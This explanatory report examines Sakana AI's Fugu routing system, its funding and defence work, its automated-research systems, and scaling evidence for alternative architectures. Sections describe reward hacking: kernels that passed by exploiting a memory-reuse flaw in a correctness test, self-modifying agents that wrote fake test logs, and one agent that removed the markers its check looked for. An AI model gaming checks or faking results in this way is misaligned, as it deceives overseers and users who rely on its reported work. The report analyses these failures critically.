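The standard version of Fugu picks one model each time it receives an input. Its coordinator is a language model with a small extra layer that gives every available model a score. Since the coordinator doesn't have to write any text, this adds little delay. To train it, Sakana had every model attempt each question several times and turned their success rates r into target shares:

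share of model j = exp(rⱼ/τ) / [exp(r₁/τ) + exp(r₂/τ) + …].

With τ at 0.1 and success rates of 90%, 80% and 40%, the shares are about 73%, 27% and 0.5%. The coordinator therefore learns that the second model is a reasonable choice and the third is not. An evolutionary search then refined its choices on whole programming tasks, during which the coordinator may switch models several times.

Fugu Ultra is slower and writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step names a subtask, the model that should do it and the earlier results that model may see. Sakana trained Ultra by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 0 for an unreadable plan, 0.5 for a readable plan that gave a wrong answer and 1 for a correct answer. Models within a plan don't see each other's tool use unless the coordinator shares the result, because later models otherwise tended to follow the first model's approach.

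In one test, GPT-5.5 built a server for a software package and got a response when testing it. Fugu Ultra then had Claude Opus 4.8 look for risks, and Claude found that the response had come from a different server left running by mistake. GPT-5.5 used these findings to finish the job.

### Fugu's scores

| Test | Fugu Ultra | Fugu | Best single model in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 73.7 | 59.0 | 69.2 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
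| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 82.1 | 80.2 | 78.2 (GPT-5.5) |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests) | 90.8 | 87.8 | 88.4 (GPT-5.5) |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 95.5 | 95.5 | 94.3 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 50.0 | 47.2 | 49.8 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| MRCRv2 (recall from long texts) | 93.6 | 86.6 | 94.8 (GPT-5.5) |

Fugu Ultra's gains in software are substantial, but many of its other gains are tiny. Its lead on GPQA Diamond, for example, is about two questions out of 198. The standard Fugu scored ten points below Claude on SWE-Bench Pro, although it could have sent every task to Claude. The gap may partly reflect differences in testing, because Sakana ran its own tests of Fugu with deliberately simple agent software but took most of the other scores from the models' makers.

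Results on Sakana's own research tasks were similarly mixed. Fugu Ultra was clearly better at writing a program that recovers the reading order of old Japanese letters, scoring 0.776 against 0.642 for the best single model, though the test covered only 25 pages. On a task to improve the training of a small language model, its average error was 0.9774 and the runner-up's was 0.9781. That difference is smaller than the variation between runs, and each system had only three runs.

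Independent evidence of Fugu's performance is scarce. Sakana AI says its defence team finished fifth in a 2026 open-source intelligence contest with Fugu's help, but the result also depended on the team's skill. The company also quotes a software engineer who said Fugu Ultra flagged more than 20 problems in a code review where other tools flagged about three. It is unclear whether that is better, because some of the flagged problems may have been false alarms.

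### The export-control claim

Sakana launched Fugu shortly after the United States placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The launch announcement, *Sakana Fugu*, presented Fugu Ultra as a match for those models "without the risk of export controls". Neither was in Fugu's pool of models. The comparison used Anthropic's published scores. It took the higher score when both Anthropic models had one for a test, which was fair to Anthropic.

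The second half of the claim is much weaker. Fugu can replace a supplier that withdraws its model, which is an advantage over relying on one company. But the three leading models Sakana named were all American, and the government that restricted Fable could restrict all of them at once.

*OpenFugu*, an outside project that rebuilt the system from Sakana's published research, also criticises the marketing of Fugu as a single model. It describes Fugu as "a policy over models", with a tiny coordinator that sends work to other models. Since a small project could reproduce the mechanism, competitors probably could too, although they would have to match Sakana's training data to get the same results.

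Later versions partly answer the objection about American suppliers. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu multi-agent system as a model* says that Fugu Ultra's second version uses a pool of open and specialised models, and that the product doesn't rely on "individual proprietary frontier models". No supplier can switch off an open model once a company has downloaded it. The wording still allows closed models in the pool, as long as no single one is essential. Fugu Ultra's second version had the best or joint-best score on five of eight tests, one of which Sakana designed. A cheaper version, Fugu Max, uses a larger pool that includes Nvidia's Nemotron models. As of early December, Sakana did not offer Fugu in the European Union because it was still working to comply with EU rules.

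Fugu still depends on scaled language models. Scores rose by as much as 7.9 points when Sakana upgraded Fugu Ultra to version 1.1, and Sakana AI's *Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu* attributes the gain to coordinating the latest frontier models. The coordinator is itself built on an existing language model, and Sakana found that a version built on Google's Gemma 4 worked as well as the original. Customers of the standard Fugu have been paying the rate of the most expensive model used for their request, with fixed prices to follow in January 2027. Sakana benefits whenever another laboratory releases a better model, but if one model became the best at everything, there would be little need for a coordinator to choose between models.

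### Sawara, a model of its own

Until 2026, Sakana adapted other companies' models for Japan instead of training a large one itself. Its Namazu models are open models from Meta and DeepSeek that it fine-tuned for Japanese language, culture and business, according to *Sakana AI Begins Work on Sawara, Japan's Homegrown Foundation Model* (Faisal, 2026). On October 26, Sakana announced a language model, provisionally named Sawara, that it will develop from scratch.

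Ha explains that some customers need more control than an adapted model allows. According to Faisal, Ha told TechCrunch that open models tend to be biased towards their creators and may refuse questions about Japanese politics. Government agencies may also want to audit the training data and run the model inside their own buildings. Fine-tuning can correct some refusals, but Sakana still wouldn't have a full record of what Meta or DeepSeek used for training.

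Sakana planned to begin pre-training the small version in December and to publish its weights in spring 2027, with a larger model to follow, according to EconoTimes' *Sakana AI Plans Sawara Foundation Model for 2027 Release* (2026). The company has not disclosed the design or parameter count.

The decision fits awkwardly with Ha's view that foundation models (large general-purpose models) are among the fastest-depreciating assets in history. In an interview covered in *Sakana AI CEO 称基础模型为贬值最快资产* (杨, 2026), Ha said that the company had deliberately avoided spending money on a large model when it started, but that training from scratch was now becoming feasible. Falling costs make Sawara more affordable but also help every competitor, so its value will probably depend more on Japanese customers' wish for control than on its performance.

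Jürgen Schmidhuber joined as chief scientific adviser in September 2026. He and Ha had written the 2018 paper *World Models*, in which an agent learned to act inside a simulation generated by a network that predicted its surroundings. Ha now wants to pre-train a world model as well as a language model, have them work together on hard tasks, and improve them with the AI Scientist, the company's automated-research system.

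### Money, banks and defence

Sakana raised 20 billion yen ($135 million) in November 2025 at a valuation of about 400 billion yen ($2.6 billion), according to Sacra's profile. EconoTimes gives $200 million for the same round. The higher figure may include later investments, since Citi and Salesforce invested after the first announcement and Sakana now lists both among its backers. Sacra puts Sakana's total funding at about $347 million, a third of what AMI Labs raised in a single round.

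Much of Sakana's business comes from Japanese finance. MUFG, the country's largest bank, has tested a Sakana system for loan decisions on real cases. Sakana has also built proposal-writing software for the SMBC banking group and is developing tools for wealth managers at Daiwa Securities. MUFG and SMBC are also shareholders in Sakana, so their business is weaker evidence of demand than business from companies with no stake in it.

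Defence is becoming more important to Sakana. In July 2026 it won a research contract from Japan's Defence Ministry to study how AI could combine and analyse information from many sources. On November 27 it set up a subsidiary, Sakana Defense, to seek orders for AI in drones and in the Self-Defense Forces' command systems. The ministry wants Japanese-developed AI for those systems, and a Sakana model is one of the candidates, according to Jiji Press's *Japan's Sakana AI Sets Up Defense-Related Unit* (2026). But Sakana also has American ties. Its investors include In-Q-Tel, which funds technology for American intelligence agencies, and its senior advisers include a retired US admiral and a former CIA station chief.

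## Sakana AI: automated research, self-improvement and how its claims held up

Sakana also builds systems that use language models to do AI research, by writing faster code, running experiments or rewriting their own software. Such systems could improve AI without ever-larger training runs, if they work well enough. Sakana's boldest claim was that its software made code for graphics chips 10 to 100 times faster, which was discredited within days in February 2025. Its more modest results have held up better, especially those that outsiders scored.

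Most of these systems use evolutionary search, with a language model writing the variants. The variants are kept or discarded based on a test, so the search can only be as good as that test.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

On February 20, 2025, Sakana announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which writes kernels, small programs that each perform one operation on a graphics chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. CUDA is Nvidia's system for programming its chips. PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, comes with its own kernels, and few engineers can write better ones by hand. Clark (2025) pointed out in *Import AI 401* that gains from AI-written kernels could compound, because faster kernels make the next generation of AI cheaper to train.

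Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, describe four stages:

1. A language model rewrites a PyTorch operation as a plain function.
2. It translates the function into a CUDA kernel and uses error messages to correct it until the output matches PyTorch's.
3. An evolutionary search makes the kernel faster. In each round, a mix of language models proposes four new kernels after seeing up to five earlier correct ones, arranged from slowest to fastest.
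4. An archive of finished kernels supplies examples for related tasks.

Each kernel cost about $15 in model fees. Sakana claimed that common operations ran 10 to 100 times faster than in PyTorch, but in its own report the median kernel was 1.34 times as fast across all 250 operations in KernelBench, a public test set. Even if every result had been sound, only a few kernels would have reached the claimed speedups.

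### Passing the test without doing the work

Users started checking the kernels as soon as Sakana released them. One found that a supposedly very fast kernel was about three times slower than PyTorch. Another user, main_horse, helped Sakana find out why the test had missed such failures.

The test ran PyTorch's version of an operation, then the new kernel, and compared their outputs. But PyTorch reuses memory without wiping it, so the memory set aside for the kernel's output could still hold the correct answer from the first run. A kernel that wrote nothing there would pass, and it would seem fast because it had done almost no work. Running the new kernel first would have exposed the problem.

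Sakana first amended its report to say that the system had avoided the correctness check in "a small percentage of cases". It then admitted that the system could also find "other novel exploits in the benchmark's tasks" and apologised, in a statement reproduced in Halfacree's *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). Ha told Nikkei Asia that the real gain would be "closer to the 10% to 100% level", according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*.

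### The revised results

In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran an improved version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks and judged nearly 90 of the tasks to be flawed.

One of these tasks, a showcase result in the original report, was to multiply a table by a diagonal matrix, which only requires scaling each row. The PyTorch version in the benchmark did the full multiplication, so a kernel that took the obvious shortcut was 51 times faster. Another task ended by converting a single number into a share of the total, which is always 1. A kernel that just wrote in the 1 was 124 times faster. Both kernels gave correct answers, but these speedups are weak evidence of the system's skill at writing kernels.

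Excluding the flawed tasks cut the average speedup from 3.13 times to 1.49 times. Lange and colleagues also built a harder benchmark, which tests each kernel with several inputs and starting values. The best kernels on it were 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch at the calculations a model performs to produce an output. Speedups were smaller for the extra calculations needed in training, and some kernels were no longer faster than PyTorch when the input size changed.

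In March 2026, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* reviewed Sakana's original archive. For each of 59 operations, a language model read the fastest kernels in turn and rejected any that skipped required work. It found an acceptable kernel for 52 operations. These kernels were only 1.13 times as fast as PyTorch on average, according to Sakana's own timings, which the study did not rerun.

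| Date | Speed relative to PyTorch | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 10 to 100 times | Headline claim for common operations |
| February 2025 | 1.34 times | Median of all 250 tasks in Sakana's report |
| Days later | 1.1 to 2 times | Ha's preliminary estimate |
| September 2025 | 1.49 times | Average for an improved system, without flawed tasks |
| March 2026 | 1.13 times | Average of 52 kernels that passed an outside review |

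The idea itself was sound. The same review reports that its own method, using the newer GPT-5.2, produced kernels averaging 2.79 times PyTorch's speed on the 59 operations, after any that cheated were removed. Sakana handled the correction fairly well, apologising promptly and publishing a much lower figure. However, by August 2026 the original announcement's web address showed only the abstract of Sakana AI's *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, which mentions neither the original claim nor the apology.

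### The AI Scientist

The AI Scientist, which Sakana first released in 2024, is meant to automate a whole machine-learning study. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, divide its work into four phases:

1. A language model proposes ideas and searches a database of papers to discard those that already exist.
2. It writes code, runs experiments and takes notes on the results.
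3. It writes the paper section by section and looks for work to cite.
4. A separate automated reviewer scores the paper.

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested the first version on recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. They found it less autonomous than they had expected, because a person had to supply example ideas and working code, which took 15 hours to prepare.

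The system labelled all 12 ideas as novel, including two that the researchers had supplied and knew were not new. One of its own ideas, micro-batching, was also a well-known technique. Coding errors stopped five of the 12 experiments from running. Others ran but were meaningless, including one that was supposed to compare four values of a setting but used the same value throughout.

The system wrote papers on the seven experiments that ran, and four of the papers contained wrong or invented numbers. One paper still had the placeholder "Conclusions Here". The automated reviewer recommended rejecting all seven but missed the most serious faults. It also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, including four that a conference had accepted.

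Beel and colleagues compared the output to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline. They were still impressed that a complete paper required only about $6 in model fees and 3.5 hours of human work. They tested one small dataset and one research topic, with GPT-4o as the language model, so their failure rates may not apply to later versions of the system.

### One workshop paper out of three

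The second version no longer needed starting code. With the organisers' permission, Sakana and its university partners submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from AI, but not which ones.

One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, while the other two fell short. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted the top-scoring paper, but the team withdrew it, as planned from the start.

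This result is valid, but the workshop's standard for acceptance was low. It accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If each of three papers has a 70% chance, the probability that at least one gets in is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. The workshop also sought negative results, which suited a system whose ideas often fail. People picked the most promising outputs at each stage but did not edit the papers. The team itself concluded that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

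### What the *Nature* paper adds

*Nature* published Lu and colleagues' account in its March 26, 2026 issue. The main additions are a fuller test of a new automated reviewer, which combines five reviews into one decision, and a comparison of papers written with different language models.

The automated reviewer matched human reviewers in balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers), but it made the opposite mistakes. The table compares its decisions on ICLR papers from 2025, which its language model could not have seen in training, with an earlier experiment on how consistently people review papers.

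| | Human reviewers | Automated reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers that it also accepted | 48% | 83% |
| Rejected papers that it also rejected | 83% | 48% |
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 66% |

The automated reviewer accepted about half of the papers that the conference had rejected. That is a serious weakness in a tool for judging AI-written research, where the main danger is that a paper looks plausible but its experiments are faulty.

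Lu and colleagues used this reviewer to show that newer language models write better papers. The model's release date explained about half of the variation in scores. Sakana AI calls this a "scaling law" of science, but the result also means that much of the AI Scientist's progress comes from models that other companies trained. The paper still lists naive ideas, faulty code and inaccurate citations among the common failures, so later versions still have some of the problems that Beel and colleagues found.

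### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, from May 2025, applies evolutionary search to an AI agent's own software. Sakana developed it with researchers at the University of British Columbia. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a program that Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. His program would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impractical for most software, so the newer system tests each change instead:

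1. Software picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions. It favours those with high scores but sometimes picks weaker ones, because an unpromising change can lead to a better one later.
2. The agent studies a record of its failures and changes its own code, for example by giving itself a better tool for editing files.
3. The new version attempts a set of programming tasks.
4. If it still works, it joins the archive with its score.

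On SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, the agent's success rate rose from 20% to 50%. The system changed only the agent's tools and instructions, and the underlying language model stayed the same.

The researchers also reported that agents sometimes cheated by writing fake logs showing that tests had passed instead of running them. The researchers then asked the system to fix this problem and scored it with a check that looked for markers left by real tool use. One agent removed the markers, which disabled the check and earned a perfect score without solving the problem.

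These cases show that an agent able to rewrite its own software can also tamper with the measurements inside it. They do not invalidate the gain on SWE-bench, which runs its own tests on the finished code and would not count a fake log as a success. The researchers deserve credit for publishing these cases.

### Why evolutionary search finds loopholes

Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. It doesn't require an intention to deceive. Suppose that one in 1,000 kernels exploits a flaw in the test and appears 100 times faster, while the best legitimate kernel is twice as fast. A search that tries 40 kernels has a 4% chance of hitting the flaw, and one that tries 1,000 has a 63% chance. If the search hits the flaw, it will keep the faulty kernel because it has the highest score, and show it to the language model as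 an example to build on.

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a study from an ICLR 2026 workshop, found the same problem beyond Sakana. It tested three leading models in five agent set-ups, using one set of tests that the agents could see and another that was hidden from them. On KernelBench, 73.8% of optimisations improved the visible score but not the hidden one. On ALE-Bench, which uses problems from programming contests, 46.8% did. These figures include ordinary overfitting, in which code happens to suit only the visible tests, so they are not rates of deliberate cheating.

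More searching increased the share of reward hacking, from 26.4% after ten steps to 57.8% after 100. Asking the agents to criticise their own work reduced that share by 17 to 19 percentage points in some KernelBench set-ups, but did not consistently help on ALE-Bench, and sometimes made the problem worse.

The outside review of Sakana's kernels found that GPT-5.2 gamed the tests more often than weaker models did, for example by returning a stored answer. In one set-up, GPT-5.2's kernels appeared to be 5.34 times as fast as PyTorch, but the figure fell to 2.85 after the reviewers removed the invalid ones. Telling the smaller GPT-5-mini not to cheat reduced the number of gamed attempts in two set-ups but increased it in two others.

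That review also calculated the shortest time in which the chip could do the work and flagged any kernel more than 10% faster than that. This check doesn't depend on comparing outputs and can catch a kernel that does almost nothing, but most of the cheating kernels in the review were not fast enough to trigger it.

### ShinkaEvolve and ALE-Agent

Sakana has some stronger evidence for its later search systems. ShinkaEvolve, an open-source program from 2025, filters out variants too similar to earlier ones, so it wastes fewer tests. Sakana reports that the program solved hard optimisation problems with only 150 samples. ShinkaEvolve also devised a new training rule for networks that divide their work among experts, as Liquid AI's laptop model does. At a 2025 programming contest, a Sakana team used it to speed up a solver they had written by hand. Sakana says the solver ran ten times faster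 after 320 trials, which cost about $60 in total.

ALE-Agent has the best independent evidence. It took first place against 804 human participants in AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, where entrants look for good solutions to problems too large to solve exactly. The organisers set the problem and scored the entries, so Sakana could not have accidentally built a faulty test. However, this was one contest, in a field where a program can score every attempt.

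### The Recursive Self-Improvement Lab

In June 2026, Sakana set up a laboratory to combine this work. Sakana AI describes four phases:

1. It will build "agent-native" models, designed from the start to act as agents rather than to chat.
2. The AI Scientist will use these models to carry out research.
3. Agents will write and test improvements to the design of their own underlying models.
4. Countries and institutions without huge data centres will use the same methods to build their own AI.

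None of the systems described here has reached the third phase, full recursive self-improvement. The fourth depends on Sakana's claim that self-improvement can run on modest computing power. If the claim is true, many more groups could attempt it, which would make oversight harder.

The evidence for that claim is thin. Sakana points to ShinkaEvolve's 150 samples, but the compute each sample needs depends on how it is tested. Running a small program takes seconds, whereas testing a new model design means training a model. Pre-training Liquid AI's LFM3-1.7B would take a thousand chips about six and a half days, so 150 such tests in a row would take the same chips more than two and a half years. Researchers can test designs on much smaller models, but the results may not carry over to large ones. Sakana also says that ALE-Agent won without "burning more inference", although the same announcement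 credits the win partly to "massive inference-time scaling".

Sakana promises to build verifiable safeguards into its systems and to publish negative results. It acknowledges that its agents have found ways around their constraints and that some of their changes passed benchmarks but failed in use. It calls these failures the central engineering problem of self-improvement, and its record supports that view.

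Sakana got better at checking its claims after February 2025. It built a harder kernel benchmark, submitted papers to blind review and entered a contest that others scored. But most of the evidence for Fugu, its main commercial product, still comes from tests that Sakana ran itself. The most useful safeguard for the new lab would be a set of tests that its agents can't see or change, preferably run by someone else.

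## Do the alternatives replace scale or depend on it?

Nearly every alternative that researchers have tested at several sizes improves with more computing power, much as language models do. The best-supported ones reduce the computing power needed for training by a roughly fixed share. The clearest evidence of a saving that grows with scale comes from comparing the transformer with the older networks it replaced. AMI Labs' claim that its approach can reach abilities language models never will is mostly untested.

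### Constants, exponents and targets

A new design can beat a scaling curve with a better constant, a better exponent or a different target. A better constant means it reaches any given error with, say, a third of the computing power, whether the model is small or large. A better exponent means its error falls faster as computing power grows, so its lead widens. A different target means it learns something that a language model can't learn at any scale.

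Suppose that a standard model and two rivals follow these curves, where C is training compute in arbitrary units:

standard: error = 3.00 / C^0.05

better constant: error = 2.84 / C^0.05

better exponent: error = 3.20 / C^0.06

| Training compute | Standard | Better constant | Better exponent | Compute saved by better constant | Compute saved by better exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.84 | 3.20 | 3 times | None (needs 3.6 times more) |
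| 1,000 | 2.12 | 2.01 | 2.11 | 3 times | 1.1 times |
| 1,000,000 | 1.50 | 1.42 | 1.40 | 3 times | 4.4 times |

A laboratory that could run only the smallest test would reject the design that performs best at the largest scale. Startups with little computing power would therefore have difficulty finding a better scaling exponent or proving that they have one.

Such a table can't include models with a different target, because a language model's error and a JEPA's error measure different things. Researchers can compare the two only by their results on a shared task.

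### How the transformer pulled ahead

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared transformers with the LSTM, an older network that carries a fixed-size memory from token to token. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they estimated that switching from LSTMs to early transformers reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 352.

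Most other improvements raised efficiency by only a small constant factor. When Gundlach and colleagues removed several refinements added since 2017, the transformer's scaling exponent barely changed. They attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose value depends on scale: the switch to transformers and Hoffmann's better balance between model size and data.

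The largest transformer in the controlled experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the factor of 352 comes from a very long extrapolation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which analysed published results from hundreds of models, found that changes in exponents contributed almost nothing. But historical models differ in many ways at once, which makes exponents hard to isolate. The controlled experiments are therefore more convincing about the direction of the effect than about its size.

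If algorithmic gains depend on scale, Sakana AI is less likely to achieve the self-improvement it hopes for on modest computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms add nothing until training compute catches up.

### Hybrids save a fixed share

*An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) compared a pure Mamba-2 model with a transformer, both trained at Nvidia on the same data and with about eight billion parameters. After 1.1 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 scored 29% on the MMLU benchmark, compared with 46% for the transformer. After 3.5 trillion tokens, the gap had narrowed to 1.4 points, but Mamba-2 still struggled to look up numbers in a phone book included in the prompt. A hybrid model that used attention in four of its 56 layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks,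 by an average of 2.65 points.

That study matched data and approximate size. Bae, Acun and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models*, matched computing power instead and found that hybrids were up to 2.9% more accurate than models built from one kind of layer. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) fitted scaling curves and also found that hybrids consistently outperformed full attention at equal computing power.

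The best evidence on whether this lead is a constant or an exponent comes from the Allen Institute for AI. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, trained transformers and hybrids at seven sizes, from 60 million to a billion parameters, each on five amounts of text. They then fitted Hoffmann's formula to both designs. The exponents were statistically indistinguishable. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, the part of the error that shrinks with more text was 83.7 / D^0.22 for the hybrid and 94.9 / D^0.22 for the transformer, where D is the number of training tokens. To make this part equally small, the transformer would need

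(94.9 / 83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.8

times as much text. That is a better constant, and a valuable one.

Merrill and colleagues also project that the saving in training text will grow from 1.3 times at a billion parameters to 1.9 times at 70 billion. This projection goes far beyond their data, and even at 10²² operations, the 95% interval for the difference in error includes zero. In a full training run with seven billion parameters, however, the hybrid matched the MMLU score of Olmo 3, a similar transformer, with 49% fewer tokens, and its prediction error on web text with 35% fewer, although the two recipes differed slightly in other ways.

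They also prove that hybrids can do something that neither kind of layer can do alone. Their example is a program that swaps the values of five variables many times, then uses one of them to look up an entry in a long list. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can't follow an unlimited number of swaps, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, and a layer with a fixed-size memory can't hold an unlimited list. But a transformer can write down each swap in its chain of thought, so its limit applies mainly to answers it has to give at once.

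### Diffusion costs more to train, unless text is scarce

*Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text* (2024), by researchers who later created LLaDA, found that a masked diffusion model needed about 16 times the training compute of an autoregressive model to reach the same error. In *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), Wang, He and colleagues trained about 1,700 models to see how much of the gap came from outdated methods. For each design, they trained models of several sizes at each of five compute budgets, then compared the lowest errors.

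| Diffusion design and scoring | Compute needed, relative to an autoregressive model |
|---|---|
| Whole text at once, scored with the usual upper bound | 17.8 times |
| The same models, scored in the order they fill blanks | 12.8 times |
| Blocks of 32 tokens | 9.6 times |
| Blocks of 32, with separate layers for finished text and blanks | 7.8 times |
| Blocks of 8, with the same separation | 4.6 times |
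| Blocks of 4, with the same separation | 3.0 times |

About a third of the original gap was therefore an artefact of scoring. Much of the remaining improvement came from making diffusion more like autoregression, since a model with blocks of one token would be autoregressive. Smaller blocks also limit how many tokens the model can write per pass, and writing many at once is the reason to use diffusion. Kuleshov, Inception's co-founder, helped supervise the study, so he has an interest in a small gap, but the methods are transparent and the result still favours autoregression.

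The exponents were nearly equal, at 0.062 for the autoregressive model and between 0.062 and 0.066 for diffusion. If the difference for whole-text diffusion is taken at face value, each tenfold increase in compute would shrink its disadvantage by about 14%, and it would need about 17 such increases to catch up. For practical purposes, diffusion improves with compute at the same rate as the autoregressive model but stays behind it by a constant factor.

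However, the model with the lower prediction error isn't always more useful. In *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters. The uniform-state diffusion model, which starts from random tokens, had a worse prediction error than the autoregressive model but did better on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

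The comparison also shifts in favor of diffusion models when developers run out of new text. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 models of each kind on small collections of text repeated up to 800 times. On 100 million tokens, the best autoregressive model reached an error of 3.71 after 50 passes and then began to overfit. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 passes and was still improving. Ni and colleagues reported a similar crossover the same year.

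To measure the value of repetition, Prabhudesai and colleagues used the formula

useful data = U + U × R × (1 − e^(−(passes − 1)/R)),

where U is the amount of unique text and R sets how quickly repetition loses its value. They estimated R at about 32 for autoregression and 513 for diffusion. By this formula, 100 passes are worth about 31 passes' worth of new text to an autoregressive model and 91 to a diffusion model.

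This advantage takes a great deal of computing power to exploit. In their fit, the compute at which diffusion catches up grows with the amount of unique text to the power 2.174, so ten times the text requires about 150 times the compute. For 100 million tokens, diffusion catches up at about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations. For the 22 trillion tokens that Liquid AI used, the formula gives about 2 × 10³¹, roughly 90 million times what LFM3's pre-training took. An extrapolation that long is unreliable, but it suggests that the advantage matters for small languages or medical records long before it matters for web text.

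Researchers also disagree about whether the gain comes from diffusion itself. Prabhudesai and colleagues attribute it to training on predicting tokens in many orders, and an autoregressive model trained on 16 orders came close to diffusion. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes it mainly to randomly hiding tokens, and reports that ordinary models do as well or better with dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters). Prabhudesai and colleagues had tried hiding tokens and dropping attention weights without success, so the results may depend on tuning. Under either explanation, a large laboratory could get the benefit without switching to diffusion.

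### World models follow scaling curves too

The most informative scaling study of a JEPA comes from Meta, LeCun's former employer. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained predictors with 22 million to eight billion parameters on about 15,000 hours of robot video, all with the same frozen encoder. They fitted a curve to the models with up to two billion parameters, and it accurately predicted the errors of the four- and eight-billion-parameter models.

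In simulated kitchens, abilities appeared in a regular order as compute increased:

| Ability | Training compute at which it appeared |
|---|---|
| Moving the arm to a position | About 10²⁰ operations |
| Moving while holding an object | About 3 × 10²⁰ |
| Reaching around an obstacle | About 10²¹ |
| Pushing an object towards a target | About 10²² |

These results suggest that predicting representations does not remove the need for scale, though the predictors have used modest amounts of computing so far. The largest used 9.5 × 10²² operations, less than half of what Liquid AI used to pre-train a language model for phones. The fitted curves also suggest that the predictors are close to the lowest error they can reach with the current data and training, so more computing power alone may not improve them much.

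Given only one picture of the final goal, the eight-billion-parameter model used a real robot arm to grasp objects in 67% of trials, lift them in 50%, and pick them up and place them in 27%. The researchers also tested π0.5, which builds on a pre-trained vision-language model and follows written instructions. It succeeded at the same tasks in 5%, 0% and 53% of trials, respectively. The models were trained differently and received different kinds of instructions, so the comparison isn't fair. But π0.5's success at the hardest task weakens the claim that systems built on language models can't learn physical skills, which is much easier to defend for models that learn from text alone.

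Models that generate visible scenes seem to follow similar curves. *RayDer* (2026), which generates new views of a scene from video, reports that an ordinary power law in compute fits its results well. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) uses power laws to plan a nine-billion-parameter video model for driving. Neither study shows that a model with lower error has learned correct physics, and Kang and colleagues' experiments with colliding shapes give reason to doubt it.

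### What the companies have done

The startups' statements and decisions suggest they need scale. Inception says the scaling laws of autoregressive models also hold for diffusion models. Liquid AI trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 22 trillion tokens and added attention layers. Sakana now trains a language model from scratch, and World Labs sold itself to a chipmaker.

But a method that needs scale can still be better than the alternatives. The transformer needed scale too, and its advantage over the LSTM was much smaller in small models. A company whose design needs a third of the usual computing power also has good reason to use the computing power it saves on a larger model. The companies' conduct is evidence against the stronger claim that clever design makes large budgets unnecessary.

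### When large laboratories adopt the alternatives

A better method may not help the startup that promotes it, because larger laboratories can adopt it too. Suppose a startup has one unit of compute, a large laboratory has 100, and the startup's design cuts the compute needed for training by two-thirds. The startup can now do what would otherwise take three units. If the laboratory adopts the design, it can do what would otherwise take 300. A design that improved the scaling exponent would favour the laboratory even more, because the saving would grow with scale.

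Large companies have already absorbed much of this work. They make diffusion language models and hybrids, some trained on as many as 36 trillion tokens, according to Merrill and colleagues, and Meta is still developing JEPAs after LeCun's departure. A startup may keep its lead for a while, because a laboratory that switches has to rewrite software and risk an expensive training run on a less familiar design. Absorption is a strong argument against some of these startups as independent businesses, but not against their ideas, since laboratories adopt methods that work.

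### Experiments that would settle it

For hybrids and diffusion, researchers would need to train each design at several budgets between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ operations, tune each one separately and repeat some runs. If the exponents were 0.05 and 0.06, as in the example above, the relative saving would grow about fourfold over that range, which would be easy to detect. A run of 10²⁴ operations would occupy a thousand chips for about a month if each sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Several of the startups could afford that. Researchers would also need to compare diffusion with autoregressive models that use the best available dropout and weight decay when text is scarce, and to test both kinds of model on reasoning with the same amount of time.

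The useful comparison for Sakana is between a group of models and a single model that uses the same total computation on each question, including repeated attempts.

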